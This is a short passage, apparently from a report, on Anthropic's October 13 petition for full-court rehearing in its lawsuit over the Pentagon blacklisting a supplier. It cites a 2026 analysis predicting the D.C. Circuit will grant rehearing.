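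Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The lawsuits are about whether the Pentagon may blacklist a supplier, so they are unlikely to settle how often a model like Claude would choose the wrong target.
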